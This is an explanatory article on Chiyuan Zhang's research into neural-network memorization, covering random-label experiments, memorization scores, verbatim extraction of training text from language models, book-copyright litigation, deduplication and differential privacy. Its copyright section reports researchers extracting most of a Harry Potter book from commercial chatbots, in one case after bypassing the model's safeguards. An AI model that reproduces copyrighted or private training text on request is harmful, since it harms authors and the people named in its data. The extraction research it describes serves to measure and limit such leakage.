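# Chiyuan Zhang's research on memorization in neural networks, from generalization to privacy, copyright and safety

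## Why a network that memorizes its training data can still predict well

Chiyuan Zhang is a machine-learning researcher at Google who studies memorization in neural networks, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots. Training adjusts a network's many numerical parameters, or weights, until it gives the right answers on a collection of examples. In the process, the network learns general patterns, such as what a dog looks like, but it also memorizes particular details, such as the label on one odd photograph, the opening paragraphs of a novel, or somebody's Social Security number. Memorization raises copyright and privacy questions because a network may later reproduce what it has stored. It also raises an older scientific question about why networks that memorize so much work at all.

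Zhang received his doctorate from MIT in 2018, as a student of the theorist Tomaso Poggio. In 2016, while an intern at Google Brain, a Google research group, he led the experiment that made him well known, and he later joined Google. Nearly all his papers have several authors. *Chiyuan Zhang*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists work up to late 2025, when he and colleagues published VaultGemma, a language model built for privacy.

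### The random-label test

A model's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong, and its test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. The generalization gap is the difference between the two. Textbooks treat a large gap as the sign of overfitting, which means the model has learned the quirks of its training examples along with the general pattern. The usual advice was to choose a model too simple to learn those quirks, or to constrain a more flexible one.

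By 2016 the best image classifiers had far more parameters than training examples, yet they predicted well. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether this was because something in the networks' design kept them from memorizing. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labeled an airplane. They then trained the same networks with the same settings.

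A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 89% after training on the true labels and about 10%, which is chance, after training on the random ones. The 89% run used standard regularization methods that the random-label run did not. Without them, test accuracy with the true labels was 85.75%, which is the fair comparison. Results were broadly similar on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

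| Data and labels (no restraints) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On CIFAR-10, randomizing the labels alone widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 14 percentage points to 90. Zhang and colleagues did not retune the training settings, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks could even fit images of random noise. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks learned whatever pattern was left in the data and memorized the rest.

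### Which explanations the test rules out

Theories of generalization usually supply a bound: test error is at most training error plus a penalty for the flexibility of the model. One standard penalty is Rademacher complexity, which for a family of models H and n examples x₁, …, xₙ is

R(H) = E [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin and E is the average over tosses. In words, it is how well the best model in the family can match random labels. The experiment comes close to measuring this directly, and the answer is "perfectly", so R(H) is about 1, its maximum. A bound with that penalty allows any test error whatever.

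The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension has the same problem. It is the largest number of examples on which a family of models can produce every possible labeling, and a useful bound needs that number to be well below the number of training examples. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* rightly adds that this does not contradict VC theory, since a bound that only guarantees a test error of at most 100% is still true, even though it is no help.

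Uniform stability fails for another reason. It depends on the training procedure rather than the family of models, and measures how much the result can change when a single training example is swapped. It is a worst-case measure that ignores the labels, so it has the same value for the true data and the randomized data. Any bound based on it must allow the 90-point gap on random labels, so it cannot guarantee the 14-point gap on true ones. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication with a survey of later work, turned this into a general test, by which a measure that is the same on both datasets cannot explain generalization.

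The remaining possible explanation was regularizers, the restraints placed on a network during training. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and data augmentation adds cropped or recolored copies of the images. All of them helped. On ImageNet, test accuracy was 77.84% with all three and 59.80% with none, and augmentation alone recovered most of the difference (72.95%). But random guessing would score only 0.1%, so regularizers weren't necessary for generalization. They weren't enough to prevent memorization either, since the ImageNet network fitted 91% of its random labels even with dropout and weight decay switched on. The one exception, which gets little attention, was AlexNet, an older design that failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 once it had weight decay.

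The paper also contains a short proof that memorizing takes surprisingly few parameters. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any n labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. The network computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(a·x − bⱼ, 0), with j running from 1 to n.

We can choose a direction a (d numbers) along which no two of the points coincide, and number the points in order along it. We then choose thresholds b₁, …, bₙ (n numbers) so that one falls just before each point. Hidden unit j outputs zero for every point before its threshold, so the network's output for the first point depends only on w₁, its output for the second on w₁ and w₂, and so on. We can therefore set w₁ to fit the first label, then w₂ to fit the second, and continue through wₙ (another n numbers).

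For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so the construction needs 103,072 weights. The Inception network had sixteen times as many. However, the construction requires a hidden layer 50,000 units wide, which is impractical, and it does not show what ordinary training will find. The evidence on that comes from the random-label runs.

### Did theory need rethinking?

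Poggio disputed the claim that classical theory could not explain the results. When he introduced Zhang's 2023 talk *Quantifying and Understanding Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* at MIT, he offered his former student an "official apology" for having teased him about it, but said he had been right to object, though it had taken him six years to prove it. He said people should have known better, because a classical linear example already showed a model fitting its data exactly and still predicting well. He still called the paper a milestone because it showed this happening in deep networks on real images.

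The fullest reply along these lines is more recent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the mistake lies in asking how many labelings a family of models could fit. What matters is how simple the model is that training actually finds. Bounds of this kind are decades old. For error rates, one of them reads

test error ≤ training error + √[ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ],

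and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here h is the trained model and P(h) is a weight assigned to it before anyone looks at the data, with the weights of all possible models adding up to no more than one. If models with short descriptions get the large weights, then ln 1/P(h) is roughly the size of the compressed model in bits, times 0.69.

A rough calculation shows how this bound passes the test that Rademacher complexity fails. If a network fits all 50,000 true labels of CIFAR-10 and compresses to 10,000 bits, the penalty is about √(6,900/100,000), or 26 percentage points, so the bound still limits the network's error on new images. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces the list cannot be compressed much below that size. Its penalty is more than 100 points, which is too large for the bound to guarantee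 anything.

Real networks do better than this invented one. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 test error, at 95% confidence, for a network with millions of parameters. He also reproduces the puzzle without a neural network, using a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty on each term that grows with the term's order. This polynomial gives a simple fit to simple data, but it also fits pure noise exactly.

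The narrow version of the 2016 claim survives, as Wilson agrees that Rademacher complexity and VC dimension do not explain these results. But it is no longer true that "we have yet to discover a precise formal measure" of simplicity for such networks. Wilson writes that Zhang and colleagues still held to this broader claim five years later, which is a little unfair, because the sentence is gone from the conclusion of the 2021 version. His complaint that they gave just one sentence there to PAC-Bayes bounds, the family his own argument belongs to, is more justified.

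But these bounds only show that a network is simple once somebody has trained and compressed it. They don't explain why training finds a compressible network among all those that fit the data equally well. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues had looked for such a bias in linear models, where the standard training method, starting from zero, finds the exact fit with the smallest weights. But small weights only partly explained why a model predicted well. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one way of preparing the images halved the test error even though the size of the weights rose from 220 to 390.

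### Why memorize at all?

It is odd that a simple model would also reproduce the wrong label of every mislabeled photograph in its training data. Storing a wrong label uses some of the network's capacity and, on the classical view, does not improve its predictions. A training procedure tuned for accuracy should not memorize such labels, but in practice it does. Wilson's argument shows that memorizing need not do harm, but it does not explain why memorizing would be useful.

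Feldman (2019) offered an explanation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Every class in a dataset is a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare. Most pictures of peacocks show the familiar blue bird, but some show white peacocks. Zhang told his MIT audience that he had not known white peacocks existed until he looked at the images his networks had memorized. The rare subpopulations make up the long tail of the data. Each is negligible alone, but together they are a substantial share of the inputs the model will receive in use.

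A subpopulation that appears exactly once among n training examples may have a true frequency of around 1 in n. More examples of it will then probably appear in the test data, and a learner that remembers the label gains about 1/n in accuracy. The example may instead be an outlier that will hardly ever recur, in which case remembering it gains almost nothing. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, and a learner that ignores one-off examples loses the useful ones, so the best policy is to memorize them all. The same applies to a mislabeled example, as long as its label is still the most likely guess. But hundreds of other pictures contradict a wrong label on an ordinary blue peacock, and Feldman grants that memorizing such a label can do harm.

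He put a price on not memorizing:

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[m].

Here err(A) is the expected test error of learning algorithm A, opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve, and m is the number of once-seen training examples that A's model still gets wrong. The factor τ₁ depends only on n and on how the frequencies α of the subpopulations are distributed:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

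The chance that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once in n draws is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once.

Feldman's example uses the Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 samples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the samples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Multiplying τ₁ by the number of these samples shows that a learner that fits none of them loses about 8 percentage points of accuracy. Feldman's own figure is about 7, presumably because a guess among ten classes is right a tenth of the time. This loss is large compared with the best achievable error in this setting, which is about 15%.

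This argument assumes that the learner cannot label a rare kind of example correctly without having seen one. If what a network has learned about blue peacocks already lets it recognize white ones, it does not need to memorize them. How often this happens depends on the network and the dataset, so it can only be found by experiment.

### The evidence from images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, set out to check. They needed a measure that applies to a single example, and they used the memorization score, which Feldman had defined the year before. For example i, with image xᵢ and label yᵢ, in training set S, it is

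mem(i) = Pr[model trained on S predicts yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[model trained on S without i predicts yᵢ for xᵢ].

A typical blue peacock scores near 0, because the network can learn to recognize it from the other peacocks. An image with a random label in CIFAR-10 would score about 0.9, because a network that wasn't trained on that image can only guess its label. Zhang describes the score as the generalization gap of one example, and the average score over a dataset equals the expected gap.

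Calculating an image's memorization score directly means retraining many times without that image, which for 50,000 images takes millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead estimated the scores by training 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 (50,000 training images in 100 classes), each on a random 70% of the data. Each image was in the training set of roughly 2,800 networks and missing from the other 1,200, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its score. The same networks give scores for all the images, as well as influence scores, which measure how much including one training image raises accuracy on one particular test image.

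About 18,000 of the 50,000 training images had memorization scores above 0.25. Feldman and Zhang paired each of these with any test image of the same class on which it raised accuracy by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which each depended on a single training image. When they deleted the training images in these pairs and trained again, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Zhang said in his talk that one would have to delete about 11,000 randomly chosen images to lower accuracy by the same amount.

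This fits the long-tail theory, which predicts that each rare training image helps the network classify one or two rare test images. However, the pairs with influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from a single session, with one image in the training data and the other in the test data. Memorizing helps with these pairs because the test image nearly repeats the training image. More than 80% of the pairs fell below 0.4, and most of those were separate pictures that looked alike, so leakage does not explain the whole effect. But the duplicates have the most influence, so they must account for a disproportionate share of the 2.54 points.

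The experiment also deletes images, which is not quite the same as keeping them but preventing the network from memorizing them. Arpit and colleagues came closer to the latter in 2017, when they used regularization to make networks worse at fitting random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real ones. They concluded that learning does not require memorization. Feldman and Zhang reply that even those networks fitted the training data with real labels almost perfectly and memorized a good share of the random labels. Their reply seems right, so the 2017 result does not settle whether learning requires memorization.

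Results on other datasets suggest that the need to memorize varies with the length of the tail. MNIST, which has little variety and thousands of examples of each digit, yielded only 35 influential pairs. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Zhang reported that removing memorized images slightly improved accuracy, up to a point. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of images with memorization scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random 32%. Memorization is therefore not always necessary, but it seems to be for varied data with few examples of each kind, which describes a lot of the data people care about.

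This makes data protection harder. The records a network most needs to memorize are unusual, and Zhang noted that the most memorized examples are also the most exposed to membership inference, in which an attacker judges from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. Limits on memorization, such as differential privacy, reduce accuracy, and Feldman and Zhang expect the loss to be largest for groups with few examples in the data.

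### Does the link hold in language models?

A language model can answer a question correctly because it has worked out the answer or because it has seen the answer before, and test accuracy alone does not distinguish the two. Xie, Huang and colleagues, including Zhang, studied this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), using puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. They fine-tuned existing language models by training them further on the puzzles, then made small changes to puzzles the models had solved. A model that solves the original but fails on the altered version has probably memorized the original. Unlike the memorization score, this test does not require retraining the model without the example.

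By that measure, fine-tuning produced heavy memorization, but it also consistently improved performance on new puzzles. Xie and colleagues also tested whether practice at one level of difficulty carried over to another, examined the models' internal states, and fine-tuned models on wrong answers, similar to the random labels used in 2016. They concluded that the models had learned to reason as they memorized. This result is weaker than the one for images, because memorization and reasoning can increase together during training without depending on each other, and these tests do not show that memorizing improved the models' reasoning.

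MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark by Kaixuan Huang, Zhang and others, points to a harmful kind of memorization. It alters hard mathematics problems just enough that the familiar method of solution no longer works. Leading models of the time were less accurate on the altered problems, and some of their errors came from applying the old method anyway. Such a model has memorized a procedure, probably from many problems. Zhang and colleagues have extended the memorization score to text as counterfactual memorization, but this score measures the effect of removing one example at a time. It would hardly register a memorized procedure, because the model would still learn it from the remaining problems.

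## How to measure what a language model has memorized

The simplest way to test whether a language model has memorized a passage is to give it the beginning and see whether it produces the rest word for word. Zhang helped develop this test. He also led the work on a second test, which extends the memorization score from images to text. A passage often counts as memorized under one test but not the other.

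### The extraction test

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), whose six authors include Zhang, set out the test that most later studies follow. The test splits a passage from the training data in two. The last 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) are the target, and everything before them is the prompt. The model continues the prompt, choosing the most likely token at every step. If it produces all 50 target tokens exactly, the target counts as extractable. In the paper's dataset, 50 tokens averaged about 25 words.

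The researchers applied the test to GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. Testing all of it would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so the researchers sampled about 500,000 passages. Long or heavily repeated passages are rare in the Pile, and a plain random sample would have missed nearly all of them. The researchers therefore drew equal numbers from each band of length and repetition, so that passages occurring 800 times were as well represented as those occurring seven times.

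They found three trends, all roughly straight lines when the horizontal axis is logarithmic:

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of passages extracted, so doubling the size added about 6.
- **Repetition.** The more often a passage occurred in the training data, the more likely the model was to complete it. Passages that occurred only a few times rarely came out.
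- **Context.** The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after a prompt of 450.

The context trend means that a failed test proves little, because a longer prompt might have worked.

A larger model might also complete more passages because it is better at predicting text. Anyone can continue a list of consecutive numbers without having seen it. To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family of models of similar size trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, and larger GPT-2 models did not complete more. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40%, so most of its completions must be memorization.

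These percentages do not describe the training data as a whole, because the sample deliberately over-represents repeated text. On a uniformly random sample, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7% of the longest passages and the largest GPT-2 model completed 2%. The overall estimate was that the larger GPT-Neo model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile that GPT-2 could not, or around 8 gigabytes of text.

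The exact-match rule also misses some copying. For passages that occurred 100 times, 15.8% of the model's outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data.

### What has changed since 2022

The size trend has held up, but only within families of models. In 2022, the 66-billion-parameter model OPT reproduced a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different collection of text, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Memorization rose almost log-linearly with size in each family, but the rates differed between families by a factor of up to 100. StarCoder, which was trained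 on computer code, had a rate close to 10%. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attributed to its larger training set. The increase of 19 points per tenfold increase in size was measured on GPT-Neo, so it is not a sound basis for predicting how much another model has memorized.

In 2022, text that occurred once in the training data was rarely extractable, but that may be less reassuring than it looked. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorize a text. They trained models on random strings of zeros and ones, which contain no pattern to learn, so the larger models could not have done better by predicting the strings from patterns. When they replaced all the strings halfway through training, the models memorized the new ones faster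 than they had the old ones. Their largest one-layer model memorized some 100-bit strings after seeing them once. These were small models trained on random strings, though, so the results may not carry over to larger models trained on real text.

Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, 2026) confirmed that longer prompts still expose more text in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also placed another document in front of the prompt, as many commercial systems do when they look something up. Some borderline passages stopped being extractable and a few others became extractable, but most of the strongly memorized passages could still be extracted.

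Newer studies also tend to replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) multiply the probabilities that a model assigns to each of the 50 target tokens. If every token has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the model should produce it about once in 200 attempts. Text the model has never seen gets a far lower probability. In one novel published after the models were trained, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached 10⁻¹³ percent.

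Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *How much do language models memorize?*. They argue that producing a text does not prove that a model memorized it, since a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. They measured storage directly by training models on random data, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 billion parameters could hold 2.7 gigabytes, so it cannot have stored most of the Pile. The estimate of 1% is still plausible, because 8 gigabytes of English text might compress to 1 gigabyte.

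The GPT-2 comparison addresses this objection for a large sample of passages, but it doesn't show whether a model completed one particular passage because that passage was in its training data. Determining that requires training models without the passage.

### Counterfactual memorization

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applies the memorization score to whole documents. A document's score is the average accuracy of models trained with it minus the average accuracy of models trained without it. Accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly when given the true text up to that point. The researchers took about two million documents from each of three datasets (news, web pages and Wikipedia) and trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained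 on any given document and about 300 had not.

Suppose a village newsletter reports that a Mrs. Odell paid a $340 fine after her goat ate the church flowers, and no other document mentions it. Suppose also that a website has 2,000 pages advertising plumbers, identical except for the name of the town. The scores might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Document | Accuracy with it in training | Accuracy without it | Score |
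|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter report | 80% | 35% | 0.45 |
| One plumber page | 96% | 95% | 0.01 |

A model that never saw the plumber page for one town still saw about 500 of the others, so leaving that page out hardly changes how well the model predicts it. The extraction test gives the opposite results. Any of these models would probably complete the plumber page word for word. The newsletter would almost certainly fail the test, since one wrong token is enough to fail, and a model that gets each token right 80% of the time will get 50 in a row only about once in 70,000 attempts.

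Exact copies lower the score quickly. A model trained without the newsletter report still has a one-in-four chance of having been trained on any particular copy of it. If one copy is enough to learn the report, k extra copies multiply the score by (3/4)ᵏ, so ten copies reduce it from 0.45 to about 0.03. In the real data, documents with more near-duplicates also tended to score lower. Near-identical notices about stock options scored around 0.04, and among the roughly 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, the correlation between the number of duplicates and the score was −0.39.

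But the two tests can agree. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may well reproduce a rare document when given a suitable prompt, and both tests would then count it as memorized. A low score also doesn't show that a text is common. Some garbled documents scored low because the models could not learn them even when they were in the training set.

In his MIT talk, Zhang compared the distinction to the one psychologists draw between semantic memory, which holds general knowledge such as the fact that Paris is in France, and episodic memory, which holds the details of particular events. We want a language model to have general knowledge but not somebody's Social Security number. The counterfactual score can roughly separate the two because general knowledge recurs in many documents and private details usually do not.

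The scores only roughly separate private text from other text. The highest scores went to text in capital letters, tables and passages in foreign languages, which are unusual in form but not especially private. News reports of specific events scored lower. A home address that has leaked onto a hundred websites would also score low, though it is no less private.

The greater difficulty is the cost of training. The experiment took 1,200 training runs with models of only about 112 million parameters each, and even hundreds of runs would be too expensive for a model that costs a great deal to train once. The experiment's models also went through their data 60 times, far more often than large models do, and memorization grew with every pass, so the size of the scores does not carry over to commercial systems.

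*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a substitute for counterfactual memorization that needs no retraining. It compares how likely a model is to produce a text after its original prompt with how likely it is after thousands of unrelated prompts. On 50 phrases from Wikipedia, this ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization.

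By this measure, 55% to 90% of the sequences that extraction tests count as memorized are just common sequences. These figures don't show that most of the 2022 result was wrong. The 90% figure comes from names only four tokens long, and Tiwari and colleagues used a much looser standard than the 2022 one, counting a 50-token passage as extractable if the model had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing it. A more troubling finding is that, among 50-token passages that each occur just once in the training data, about 40% of the extractable ones looked common.

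Neither test can list everything a model has stored. Extraction finds only what the chosen prompts bring out. The counterfactual score is an average over many training runs, so it doesn't describe the particular model a company has released. It also doesn't measure whether a user could extract the text. Zhang also noted that there is no ground truth, meaning that no independent record of what a model has memorized exists to check the scores or the influence estimates.

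### Whole books

The extraction test is more useful than the counterfactual one in a copyright dispute. Quotations and pirated copies of a bestseller are all over the internet, so removing one copy from the training data would probably change little. The book's counterfactual score would therefore be low, even though a model might be able to recite it. A court needs to know how much of a particular book a particular model can reproduce, which an average rate doesn't show.

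Cooper and colleagues measured memorization of 200 books in 14 open-weight models. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. For 43% of the *Harry Potter* text, it had at least a 50% chance of producing the correct next 50 tokens. Given only the opening words, it generated a near-exact copy of the whole book. Its average extraction rate was only about 0.6%, however, across a random sample of books from its training data.

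The results varied widely even among books by plaintiffs in the same case against Meta. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff, was extractable from each model, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Here too, longer prompts extracted more text. The extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token ones.

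Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 and still recovered long near-copies. They got 76.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without needing to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after they bypassed its safeguards, but GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4%. These were the best results for one very famous book. Most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books tested recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

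### What courts have made of the evidence

If a model can output the text of a book, it is natural to say that the model contains a copy. Whether it contains a copy in the legal sense matters because copyright law can restrict the distribution of copies and even require their destruction. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on this question in November 2025.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court held that both the outputs and the memorized text inside the model can be infringing copies. The court accepted, based on computer science research, that models can contain their training data. But it based its finding about these songs on a comparison of the lyrics with the outputs, and it ruled out coincidence because the lyrics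 were too long and complex. This comparison is essentially the extraction test applied to the works in dispute. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

A week before the Munich decision, the English High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The judge rejected the claim because the model's weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) that Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable.

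The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence of word-for-word copies of the songs, whereas Getty had dropped its claims about Stable Diffusion's outputs during the trial. The scientific evidence indicates that a model may contain one work and not another, so it is too general to say that a model does or doesn't contain copies. The English court's reasoning also allows a different result if someone shows that a model has stored a particular work.

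The amount of text that Meta's models could reproduce was one issue in the American case that Kadrey, Coates and other authors brought against the company. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria noted that even prompts designed to draw out training text had produced no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. He ruled that Meta's training was fair use, mainly because the authors had not shown harm to the market for their books. Cooper and colleagues' finding about Coates's book does not strictly contradict the 50-word figure, because they measured pieces of 50 tokens, which are usually shorter than 50 words. But the finding suggests that a plaintiff with better measurements could have made a stronger case.

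Such measurements would not help all authors equally. Cooper and colleagues argue that class actions are a poor fit for these claims because memorization varies so much from book to book. They also think a developer bears more responsibility when a simple prompt produces the text than when it takes thousands of tries.

A model's outputs may eventually matter more than its weights for copyright liability. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the European Union's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. A developer could address that liability by preventing the model from displaying copied text. Under the Munich ruling, that might not be enough, because the copy inside the model can also infringe.

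## How to limit memorization during training and when the model answers

A developer can clean the data before training, change the training procedure, or check what the model writes before anyone sees it. Zhang has worked on all three defenses and on their limits.

### Removing repeated text

Models are most likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, so the obvious first step is to delete the extra copies. The makers of C4, a widely used collection of about 360 million web pages, had already removed repeated paragraphs. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) still found 61,036 copies of one garbled 61-word sentence about wedding designs in C4.

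Lee and colleagues, including Zhang, used two methods. To find exact repeats, they joined the whole dataset into one long string and sorted every position alphabetically by the text that starts there. Copies of a passage from anywhere in the data end up next to each other in the sorted list, so a single pass finds every repeated run of 50 tokens or more.

That method misses pages that differ in a word here and there, such as advertisements that change only the name of the town. For these, the researchers cut each page into overlapping pieces of five words and measured the overlap s, the number of pieces two pages share divided by the number found in either. Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, so they used MinHash, which compares short fingerprints of the pages and flags a pair with probability

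1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The share of pairs this method flags rises sharply with their overlap, from 0.04% at an overlap of 0.5 to 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8. The researchers then compared the flagged pairs more closely and counted as near-duplicates those that differed in less than a fifth of their length. The largest group of near-duplicates in C4 had 250,933 pages.

For "Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better", Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 dataset, one on a version without near-duplicates, and one on a version without exact repeats. Each model then wrote 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the original model's tokens belonged to a 50-token copy of training text, compared with 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicates and 0.14% for the one trained without exact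 repeats. The models trained on cleaned data predicted new text as well as the original model, and sometimes better. They did worse only on test pages that had duplicates in the original training data, where the original model had an advantage because it had already seen the text.

Deduplication required few resources and had no obvious drawback, so it spread quickly. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open model of that name, all but two of the larger language models then known either used deduplication or had too little documentation to tell whether they did.

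Carlini and colleagues argue that deduplication is never complete, because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates. Deleting repeated text can also delete credit lines, which tend to recur, so a model may learn a text without learning who wrote it. Deduplication also doesn't stop a model from memorizing text that occurs only once, such as the newsletter report about Mrs. Odell's goat or a leaked medical record.

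Ordinary training gives such text some accidental protection. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found that image, speech and language models gradually forget examples that appear only early in training. But they also constructed cases in which a model never forgets, and they warn against treating forgetting as a substitute for differential privacy.

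### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of data can affect the trained model, even if that unit occurs only once. The definition compares training on two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single unit, such as one document. Training is partly random, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

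Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one unit cannot make any result more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. ε (epsilon) is often called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. Because ε is an exponent, e^ε grows quickly, from about 7.4 when ε is 2 to about 3,000 when ε is 8.

Counterfactual memorization and differential privacy both compare training with and without a given document. Counterfactual memorization measures the average difference, while differential privacy limits the difference for every document and every attack.

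Suppose a ten-digit phone number occurs in only one unit of the training data. A model trained without that unit would produce the number by chance once in ten billion tries. If ε is 2 and δ is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, a model trained with it would produce the number at most about 8.5 times in ten billion tries.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the number occurs in several units. Two units double ε to 4, and seven raise it to 14, which only limits the probability of producing the number to about 1 in 7,000. This is a worst case, but it means the choice of unit matters as much as ε. A company that trains on its users' messages may need to treat everything from one user as a single unit, as McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*.

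The standard way to meet the definition is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. It then moves the weights by the average. DP-SGD adds two steps. It clips each gradient gᵢ, shortening it to length c if it is longer than that, and it adds random noise to the sum:

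update = (1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, c/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ].

Here B is the number of examples in the batch, and the noise in each coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σc. In ordinary training, an unusual example can change the weights a lot. Clipping limits how much it can change them, and the noise makes it difficult to tell whether the example was in the training data. A program called a privacy accountant then calculates ε from the noise, batch size, number of steps and dataset size.

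The model can still learn patterns that many examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. Rare examples have few similar examples to reinforce their gradients, so the long-tail theory predicts that accuracy will fall most on them. Private training also needs very large batches, and therefore a lot of computing, so that the combined gradients outweigh the noise.

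### What a private language model costs

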